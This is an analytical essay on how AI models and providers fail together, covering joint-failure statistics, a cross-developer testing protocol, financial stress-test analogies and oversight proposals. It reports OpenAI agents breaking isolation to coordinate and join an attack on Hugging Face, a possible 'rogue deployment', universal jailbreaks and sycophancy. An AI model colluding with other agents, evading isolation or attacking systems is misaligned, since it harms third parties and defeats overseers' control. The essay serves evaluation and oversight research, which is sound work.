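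A provider may also slow down before it fails. Customers who leave early get the spare capacity elsewhere, much as the first traders to sell get the best price, so each has a reason to switch before it is sure it needs to. Automatic switching software would speed this up. Unlike the traders in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, customers who leave an overloaded provider help those who stay by reducing its load, and the harm falls on customers of the provider they move to. If every company's switching software used the same settings, the work might move back and forth and overload each provider in turn.

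Companies could reduce this problem at little cost by waiting different lengths of time before switching providers. Providers could also serve hospitals and other urgent users first. A company could pay for reserved capacity, but a provider that sold the same reserve to ten customers could not supply them all if they needed it at once. Exclusive capacity is expensive, and a company that compares vendors only by how often each one fails would see no reason to buy it.

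### What tests of single agents miss

AI agents can influence one another directly, without a shared price or service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

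According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, some of the OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because others were doing so. Each agent that joins then gives the next a reason to join, somewhat like a falling price that prompts more selling. These agents were not protecting anybody, but the same pattern could arise in protective systems made of many agents.

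Anderson acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strong this influence was. The agents that found the others were probably misbehaving already, so testing one agent might have revealed part of the problem, but it could not have shown how the group would develop or what it could do. Anderson found almost no tests of groups in developers' system cards, apart from a simulated business competition and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

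Agents can also act alike without influencing one another much. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents browse a feed of 48 news items and choose which to endorse. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Visible likes made items in those positions more popular, but many likes had no more effect than a few, and likes had no effect on items far down the list.

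The experiment shuffled the feed each time, so the agents' preference for the top of the list did not lead them all to the same stories. If they had all seen the same ranking, it would have, and whoever controlled the ranking could have directed the whole group's attention. A test of one agent can detect this preference, but a tester also has to know whether thousands of agents all read the same list to predict whether they will act on the same false report.

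## Measuring how models fail together

Suppose four developers test their models on the same 1,000 items, and each model fails 20. Every developer reports a failure rate of 2%, but that figure fits very different situations:

| | No overlap | Independent failures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model fails | 20 items | 20 items | 20 items |
| At least one model fails | 80 items | about 78 items | 20 items |
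| All four models fail | 0 items | almost none | 20 items |

If the models' failures don't overlap, exactly one model fails on each of 80 items, so a company that can use all four always has at least three that work. If the failures overlap completely, all four models fail on the same 20 items, and the company has no working model for them. Overlap has the opposite effect for a misuser, who needs only one model to comply. If the items are harmful requests, 80 of them work on some model when the failures don't overlap, but only 20 do when the failures overlap completely.

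Four scores of 2% are not enough to tell whether the models fail on the same items. That requires each model's result on each item. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to release these results alongside benchmark scores.

Some safety benchmarks already report a joint result. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming or a child's dependence on a chatbot. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. On three prompts, all seven models failed at least two of three attempts. That number could not have been much larger than 12, because the safest model failed only about 12 prompts. If failures were independent, the expected number of such prompts would be less than 0.5, even if the other six models all failed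 as often as GPT-5.4.

### Joint failure compared with chance

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, made this comparison for commercial services that recognized spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They put the results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each of three competing services. The observed joint failure rate is the share of rows in which every service failed. If the services failed independently, it would equal the product of their failure rates:

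expected joint failure rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃.

On one set of face pictures, the three services failed 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 3.8% of the pictures, but they all failed on 15.2%, four times as many. In all eleven datasets, the services failed together more often than expected from independent failures.

The ratio of the two rates can mislead when failures are rare. On one set of texts, the services each failed 7.8% to 12.2% of the time, and all failed together on 3.9%. This joint failure rate is far lower than the one for the faces, but it is 43 times the expected rate. In the four-model example with complete overlap, the ratio would be 125,000. Evaluators should therefore publish both rates along with the ratio.

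Models can also fail together because some items are hard. Suppose 10% of items are hard, every model independently fails 20% of those, and no model fails any of the rest. Each model then fails 2% of all items. Any two models both fail 0.4%, ten times as many as chance would predict from their overall failure rates, even though they share no flaw. For difficulty alone to explain Toups and colleagues' results, about a quarter of the items would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. But they also found that two dermatologists' mistakes on pictures of skin lesions overlapped more than two AI models' mistakes did. A joint failure does the same harm whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy, because a model from another developer may not help with an item that is hard for every model.

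Toups and colleagues also looked at cases in which one service became more accurate from one year to the next. These improvements reduced joint failures only slightly, but did not increase them overall. Items that both competitors failed made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. In one case, Amazon's service corrected 78 joint failures but made new mistakes on 78 other items that both competitors also failed, so the number of joint failures stayed the same. These services are out of date, but anyone with item-level results from two releases can repeat the calculation.

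### Comparing models in pairs

If two models fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

This extends the earlier formula for two equally reliable vendors. It also explains why a low correlation isn't enough, since a second model that fails differently may also fail more often.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on whether statements were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated between models of different families (0.26) than between models of the same family (0.36), but the chance that both models accepted a false statement was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind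 of probe, the correlation was again lower for different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the chance that both accepted a false statement was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Across individual pairs, that chance ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far larger difference than between the same-family and different-family figures.

Goel and colleagues designed a similarity score, CAPA, for multiple-choice tests. It corrects for accuracy, because good models agree on most answers simply by being right:

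κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

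Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, independent models would agree on 33% of questions, and κ is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would agree on 81%, and κ is 0.46. For any two models in the four-model example, κ is 1 if their failures overlap completely and −0.02 if they don't overlap at all. The value without overlap is close to zero because independent models that rarely fail would rarely fail together either.

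Goel and colleagues calculated the score for 130 models on a public leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025. The score can rise even as models fail together less often, as can the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured.

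Whether two models make the same mistake matters for some uses and not others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and separately, how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two models recommend different wrong doses of a drug, a pharmacist who compares their answers will notice that they disagree, but a patient who follows either one may be harmed.

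Figures for pairs also don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models each fail 20 of 1,000 items, and any two have 5 failures in common. All three may fail the same 5 items, or each pair may share a different 5, with no item that all three fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves the general point and gives an example with 67 models. For the mathematics test in which every model failed the same 5.2% of the problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%.

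### When answers are numbers

A pass-or-fail measure doesn't suit outputs such as prices and forecasts. Residual correlation does, because it sets aside the part that the correct response explains. Suppose three models estimate the payouts for four insurance claims and make these errors:

| Correct payout | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +$100 | +$50 | −$50 |
| $2,000 | −$100 | −$50 | +$150 |
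| $3,000 | −$100 | −$50 | −$150 |
| $4,000 | +$100 | +$50 | +$50 |

The estimates of any two models have a correlation above 0.99, because all three models roughly track the correct payout. But the residual correlation is 1 between models A and B, and 0 between models A and C. When there is no single correct response to subtract, as with the trades that Ross and colleagues studied, a regression can estimate the explained part. Their general method is to fit the regression on one set of scenarios and measure the residuals on another, so that the fit doesn't distort the result.

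The average correlation between models' errors, ρ, also gives the effective number of independent models in a group of *N*, which is *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had an average error correlation of 0.68 and carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different companies' models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' older models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent models. Surprising events make all forecasters err in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

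### Measures from banking

Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Financial economists have measures of such dependence. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, the value-at-risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of losing more than $10 billion in an ordinary week, but a 5% chance of losing more than $40 billion in a week when bank 1 is in distress. Bank 1's contribution to systemic risk is then the difference, $30 billion. Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed marginal expected shortfall, which is one bank's average loss on the days when the system as a whole does worst, typically the worst 5%.

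To adapt these measures, an evaluator would replace financial losses with harm from AI failures. Suppose model A does 2 units of harm a week in 95% of weeks and model B does 5. In the other 5%, when the models' combined harm is highest, A does 30 and B does 6. Model B does more harm on average, 5.05 units a week compared with 3.4, but model A's marginal expected shortfall is five times as high. The models' marginal expected shortfalls add up to the expected shortfall of the whole system, so a supervisor can see how much each model contributes to the harm in the worst weeks. The total leaves out any extra damage that failures do because they coincide, which would have to be estimated separately.

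Neither measure identifies causes. A high CoVaR for model A could mean that its failures spread to other models or that one attack hit them all.

Both measures need a common unit of harm and long, dated records of failures from every company. If a model is in distress in 5% of weeks, the worst 5% of those weeks amount to one week in 400, or about one every eight years. Economists can use banks' daily share prices, but AI models have no such prices, and developers replace models long before eight years have passed.

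Tests could replace some of this history. An evaluator could try 200 attack methods on every model, with 50 requests per method, and treat each method like a trading day. The ten methods that do the most harm across all models are the worst 5%, and a model's average harm on those ten is its marginal expected shortfall. The result depends heavily on which methods the evaluator includes.

### Why tests under normal conditions mislead

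Suppose two models each fail on 1% of ordinary requests, independently of each other, so both fail on 0.01%. One request in 100 uses a new kind of attack, and both models fail together on 35% of those. Over all requests, both fail about 0.36% of the time, 36 times the rate on ordinary requests. An evaluator who left out the attack would miss 97% of the joint failures.

Even the format of a question can hide joint failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested models on graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the answer choices, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 such questions (12.7%). This is probably partly because when many models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to happen on the right answer.

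Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use a simulation of two AI trading agents to illustrate the effect of stress. Each agent's return depends partly on a shared signal and partly on chance. Under stress, the probability that both agents lose money in the same period (a joint drawdown) rises from 39.2% to 79.3%. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce these two figures, so they are not a finding about markets.

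The settings raise the correlation between the agents' returns from 0.21 to 0.81, but they also raise each agent's chance of a loss from 60% to 85%. Two independent agents with those chances would both lose money 36% of the time in calm conditions and 72% under stress. So of the 40-percentage-point rise in the chance that both agents lose money, about 36 points come from each agent doing worse and about 4 from their returns becoming more correlated. An evaluator who tested each agent alone would have found most of the deterioration if the tests included stress.

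In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) argue that trading agents can make similar forecasts without having similar internal representations, and the reverse. In their model, an agent turns market data into features and then weights the features to make a forecast. Two agents might both ignore how many buyers are left in the market, yet make different forecasts from day to day because they weight other features differently. If the buyers disappear, both agents miss it. Two other agents might use different features but make the same forecasts in normal times, then disagree in a crisis.

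Qiu and Han prove that the gap between two agents' forecasts has an upper limit, which shrinks as the agents' features become more alike. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that similar features destabilize markets. They suggest measuring similarity across a range of market conditions, with extra weight on stressed ones.

Outsiders usually can't inspect commercial models' internal representations, and inspecting them may not reveal more independence than the models' answers do. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes of these representations made fewer errors than the models' written answers, but the probes' errors overlapped about as much (a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers). Testing models' answers under stress is more practical, and it directly measures the disagreement that matters to users.

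### A protocol for testing joint failure

The following steps assume an evaluator, whoever that may be, with access to every major developer's models.

1. Decide which danger to measure. For models that should back each other up, count the items that all of them fail. For misuse, count the items on which at least one complies.

2. Write new items, keep them hidden from developers, and give every model the same ones. If developers can train on the items, scores may improve without the models becoming safer. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues published 500 prompts but kept others back, so that they can later check whether models have merely learned the published ones.

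3. Run each item several times, with the safeguards that customers get. Each run should be independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions seemed linked when a whole run used the same random seed or the same worked examples. The link disappeared with independent runs. Some models also prefer certain answer letters, so the evaluator should shuffle the options.

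4. Check the grading, especially on items that every model fails, because a mistake in the answer key looks exactly like a joint failure. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, although removing those items changed the models' average error by only about 5%. AI graders need checking too. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. All three judges in *CAREBench* were also among the seven models it tested, so they could have missed failures that they would have made themselves.

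5. Publish the result of every model on every item. Code numbers can replace the items, so that outsiders can calculate the overlap without seeing the questions.

6. Repeat the test under stress, for example with new attacks, very long conversations, or false information of the kind that misled the traders in Ross and colleagues' simulation. Report how much worse each model does separately from how much more the failures overlap.

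7. Weight the results by deployment. Suppose the four models in the opening example account for 40%, 27%, 21% and 12% of use. With no overlap, an item disrupts at most 40% of use, but with complete overlap, 20 items disrupt all of it. The average is 2% either way, so the evaluator should report how often an item disrupts more than, say, half of use. Shares for each sector would be better still, since a model with 12% of the whole market could have 80% of hospitals.

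8. Test combined systems as people use them, including votes, backups, and one model checking another. Separate results are not enough, as the majority vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* did worse than the best single model. Gorbett and colleagues add that errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's text than when both judge the same fixed statement. For misuse, the evaluator should also try splitting a harmful task between a capable model and a compliant one.

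9. Repeat the test with each new generation of models, and count how many of the corrected failures had defeated every other model too. If each model's failures fall while joint failures rise, the models are following the pattern of the two-bank example.

The evaluator can't test every combination, because 38 models make more than 500,000 groups of five. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* offers a way to choose among them by measuring how much further a file-compression program can shrink two models' responses together than separately, after correcting for length and the characters used. When groups answered by majority vote, those whose responses had little in common by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

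When nobody knows the answer to a question, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 such pairs, they share at least 6 errors. The true number may be much higher, because the check can't detect an error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

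### How many items a test needs

Measuring rare joint failures requires very large tests. If the models never all fail on the same item in a test of *n* independent items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true joint failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 1,000 items, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 items with no joint failures. The 5.2% joint failure rate in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* comes from 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

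Detecting a change in the joint failure rate is harder than measuring the rate once. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% between two generations of models, an evaluator who writes new test items for each round needs roughly 4,700 items per round to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Similar items also add less information than independent ones. If an attack method that works on one request nearly always works on others, testing 50 requests for each of 200 methods provides little more information than testing 200 independent items.

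Testing the models in order reduces the number of answers needed to find joint failures. Any item that every model fails must be among the failures of the most reliable model, so the evaluator can run that model first and give the others only the items it fails. If it fails 1% of 30,000 items, testing four models takes fewer than 31,000 answers instead of 120,000. Somebody still has to write all 30,000 items, and this method doesn't count the items on which only some models fail.

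The evaluator can also include more items likely to make several models fail, and weight them by how common they are in real use. But those weights may be little more than guesses. In the earlier example, the joint failure rate was 0.36% when the new attack made up 1% of requests. If it made up 2%, the rate would be 0.71%. Testing more items would not show which rate is right or reveal attacks nobody has thought of yet.

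## Who could test across developers, and the drawbacks

An evaluator needs access to several developers' models to test how they fail together. A few organizations already have this access, and the Bank of England has run an exercise in finance that an AI evaluator could copy. But most outside testing of AI covers one model or company at a time, and a central evaluator would create its own risks.

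### Tests that cover more than one developer

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. A company that tests only its own models can't discover that a rival's models share a weakness. But the two companies mainly reported how each model performed, not how often their models failed on the same items.

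METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures.

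METR had more access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, but it still depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could leave without public notice or have non-public information removed, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. A count of joint failures requires such comparisons, and an unannounced exit would distort it. If the developer with the weakest safeguards left, the tests would find fewer harmful requests that work on at least one model, so the public would look better protected than it is.

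Government institutes also test models from several developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Every system therefore had a weakness, though not necessarily the same one. The American institute, CAISI, focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Mehta notes that it has no power to make companies report incidents.

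In the EU, developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which could therefore look for patterns across companies. But under the Code of Practice each developer assesses its own models, and Mehta points out that the rules largely don't cover AI tools a company builds only for its own use.

Under a voluntary White House accord from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. An auditor that works for one company has no access to the others, and one that works for several would need their permission to compare them.

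Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Alerts help developers find weaknesses their models share with little effort, because a developer that hears of an attack on a rival's model can try it on its own model. But alerts cover only failures that somebody has already noticed, and Google and Meta did not sign.

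### How the Bank of England tested a whole system

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank would survive a crisis. The Bank of England (2024) instead asked roughly 50 firms how they would react to the same imaginary crisis, and worked out how their reactions would affect one another. The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearinghouses. In the scenario, geopolitical tensions cause ten trading days of sharp price moves, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

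In the first round, investment firms calculated their losses and cash needs day by day and said what they would sell, borrow or pledge. Banks said how much they would lend to those firms and how many bonds they would buy from them. The Bank added up the plans, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what each firm expected others to do with what those others planned. For the second round, it used the combined plans to make the scenario worse and asked the firms what they would change.

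The comparison revealed a shortage that no firm could have seen alone. More than half of the fund managers thought they could meet some urgent needs by borrowing extra cash against their bonds. But for over a third of those managers, every participating bank would have refused at least one of their funds.

The corporate bond market also came under severe pressure in the exercise. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of bonds, but banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books, and other buyers would have arrived slowly. Part of this pressure came from a safety measure, the larger reserves that liability-driven investment funds have held since the 2022 crisis. These reserves helped keep the government bond market working, but the funds then hurried to refill them by asking pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and the schemes raised some of that by selling corporate bonds.

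The Bank also noticed that many firms estimate risk from recent data. As past crises drop out of the data, the firms' limits loosen together, and a new crisis could tighten them all at once.

The firms described what they planned to do, and they might act differently under real pressure. The results can also go out of date quickly. In October 2023, the date the exercise used, hedge funds were lending more than they borrowed in the market for loans backed by government bonds. About a year later, they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that in a similar shock, a 10% cut in this lending could now make hedge funds sell up to £5 billion of government bonds, compared with the £4.7 billion that all non-bank firms together sold in the exercise.

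The exercise did lead to action. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) mentions changes under consideration to make this lending more reliable. A second exercise, on private markets, began in December 2025.

An AI version could ask companies what they would do if their main provider were down for three days. Suppose 20 companies name the same backup provider, which has 30% of its capacity to spare, and each company needs 5% of that provider's total capacity. Each plan works alone, but the backup can take only six of the companies. In the second round, the evaluator would tell the companies about the shortfall and ask what they would do instead. The evaluator would not need access to the models.

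Such an exercise would complement tests of developers' models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they will use the models but may not know the weaknesses.

### Calls for an AI stress test

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee similarly urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to stop taking a "wait and see" approach and run AI-specific stress tests for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

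Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but agreed that stress tests are valuable. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents would all act alike. That work could also examine how to design agents' goals so that they take account of public policy.

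The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, so that regulators could oversee the services they supply to finance. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during the year. In July, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was still stressing the need to start the scheme.

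A British stress test would leave out most of the foreign firms that use the same models. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. In that role, he warned the G20 on 31 August that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The board's AI work for 2026 gives priority to sound practices for financial institutions, according to Breeden. Such guidance can make each institution safer without reducing the number that depend on one model.

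By October, the Bank of England was considering AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise on private markets includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it tests AI as an investment rather than as a tool that many firms share.

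In November the Bank announced that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a test of how firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, and a separate exercise on how authorities would respond to several such incidents at once. These plans meet part of the committee's request, but they deal with attacks and outages rather than with AI systems that all trade the same way. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has, however, examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

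### Mehta's early-warning scheme

Mehta proposes a permanent oversight system for developers, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. It would start with the AI that developers use internally, because those models are often the most capable and the least regulated.

In the first part of the scheme, developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators tell a government coordinator about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes each to a group of specialists in cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. These groups are independent of the developer concerned and have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network.

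In the second part, three metrics determine how strict a developer's safeguards must be. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the computing power used for training, measured in operations. *A* is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and *R* is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. *A* and *R* both range from 0 to 1.

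The second metric, cumulative red-team hours, adds up the time that experts spent trying to break the model:

CRTH = Σ *hᵢ* × *ιᵢ* × *αᵢ*.

For each tester *i*, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is a weight for independence and *α* is a weight for access. The third, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Mehta doesn't specify how to combine the test results into this score.

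Mehta gives an example with invented figures. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has an estimated autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, which gives an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10^25. These estimates are uncertain because the developer has disclosed little about the model's access to tools. The coordinator therefore uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the developer's limited disclosure moves the model into that tier.

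Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the developer:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total of 588 is below the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires, and the model's robustness score of 0.62 is below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access, block it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, add no new users, and pay for more outside testing.

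All three metrics describe one model at a time, and the coordinator combines them only afterwards. If two models each have an ECAR of 3 × 10^25, the total is 6 × 10^25 whether they would always fail together or never fail together.

To account for overlap, the coordinator instead watches for signs of it, such as the same kind of jailbreak working on two developers' models within one reporting period, and tracks what developers have in common. Mehta acknowledges that nobody can yet measure these links well, and that banking needed decades of regulatory reports to do so. A small change would improve the scheme. The robustness score already comes from a standing set of tests, so if every developer ran the same items and reported the result for each, the coordinator could count joint failures directly.

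Another problem is that ECAR's scales are relative. If every model's reach doubles, each model's *R* stays the same, so ECAR doesn't rise even though a failure would now affect twice as much. Safety thresholds that developers set relative to competitors have a similar problem. Mehta also wants requirements to tighten whenever the industry's total ECAR grows quickly, but a shared rise in reach wouldn't trigger this. Mehta's two other warning signs, progress on tests of AI agents and models crossing dangerous-capability thresholds, might reveal a rise in autonomy but not in reach.

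Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because no US agency has the authority to run the scheme. Mehta anticipates the criticism that ratios and tiers could give false assurance when the numbers behind them are rough estimates, and proposes testing the metrics in simulated incidents and revising them if they fail. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not yet justify relaxing other safeguards for a model that scores well.

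### Antitrust law and dangerous findings

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on and what sensitive information they may exchange. Developers might therefore hesitate to compare test results, and be even more reluctant to agree on a joint delay. An independent evaluator avoids much of the problem with comparing results, because the developers need not exchange anything with one another. The Bank of England, for example, collected firms' plans itself and left the scales off one chart to keep the data anonymous. Lawmakers can also make exceptions, as the United States did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

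Agreements among companies to use different AI vendors would be harder to defend, because deciding together who buys from which vendor would be dividing up a market. A regulator could set limits without any such agreement.

A list of attacks that work on every major model would be very useful to criminals, and a leak becomes more likely as more organizations hold it. If each of ten organizations independently has a 2% chance of leaking the list, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The evaluator can reduce this risk by showing each developer only its own model's failures, and by waiting for repairs before publishing any results, even a coded table. A developer that doesn't know which of its failures are shared may repair the wrong ones first, so the evaluator would have to suggest an order. Leaving the weaknesses undiscovered is also risky, because attackers can search for them too.

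A government coordinator could also misuse what it learns. Mehta warns that it might spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish companies that fall out of political favour. Proposed protections include legal limits on how the coordinator may use reports, a ban on collecting the models themselves, and a date on which the scheme would end unless lawmakers renewed it. These would help only in a country where courts can enforce them against the government.

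### Gaming the measures

Once a metric determines how strict the rules are, developers have a reason to improve their score rather than their model. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculated their own risk. International rules now require a bank to use at least 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method, even if its own method gives a lower one. Mehta suggests similar remedies for AI, such as using standard tables to assign values for autonomy and reach, publishing both the developer's figure and the standard one, and penalising misreporting.

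Developers could also exploit a measure that compares the joint failure rate with the rate expected by chance. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of items and both fail on 1%, which is 25 times the 0.04% expected by chance. If one developer lets its model fail on another 2% of items that the rival handles correctly, joint failure stays at 1%, but the rate expected by chance doubles and the ratio drops to 12.5. The model then looks more independent even though it has become worse. A regulator should therefore base requirements on the joint failure rate itself.

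### What it costs to require variety

If tests find too much overlap, a regulator may want companies to use different models, which can leave some of them with a worse one. Suppose two hospitals can choose between a model that fails on 1% of days and another that independently fails on 3%. If both use the better model, they are both without AI on the same 1% of days. If a rule makes one hospital use the weaker model, both are without AI on only 0.03% of days, but exactly one is without it on 3.94%. The rule is worthwhile only if a joint failure does more than about four times as much harm as a single one. If the two models' failures have a correlation of 0.3, a joint failure has to do more than six times as much harm.

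The hospitals would do better if both used the better model and kept the weaker one as a backup with enough capacity to serve both. Each would then lose service on only 0.03% of days if the two models fail independently. A regulator could therefore require tested backup capacity before it tells anyone which model to use. Where companies can't keep a backup, they could be charged for adding to common exposure, as in the proposed surcharge on credit default swaps. A company that strongly needs the best model could then still pay to use it.

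### One auditor for everyone

A central evaluator can also create a shared risk. Before 2008, many investors relied on the same few credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. If every developer relied on one auditor or one test, a flaw it missed could remain in every model.

Suppose four developers' models share a serious flaw, and any auditor has a 10% chance of missing it in a given model. An auditor who misses it in one model also misses it in the others, but different auditors' mistakes are independent. A developer repairs the flaw if it hears about it:

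| | At least one model keeps the flaw | All four keep it |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor for all four developers | 10% | 10% |
| Four auditors who keep findings private | 34% | 0.01% |
| Four auditors who share findings | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Separate auditors make it far less likely that all four models keep the flaw. But if the auditors don't share findings, it is more likely that at least one model keeps it, which is worse if the flaw lets people misuse a model. Sharing findings solves both problems, so the alerts promised in the Paris Call would be more valuable if the accord's auditors took part.

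Auditors who train together and use the same tools will miss many of the same things. Mehta would give less credit for hours spent on attacks that other testers have already tried on the same model. The coordinator could apply the same rule across developers, so that a team repeating one routine at four companies gets less credit than four teams with different methods.

An evaluator can still use a common test to count joint failures. Separate teams could search for new flaws and add what they find to the next version.
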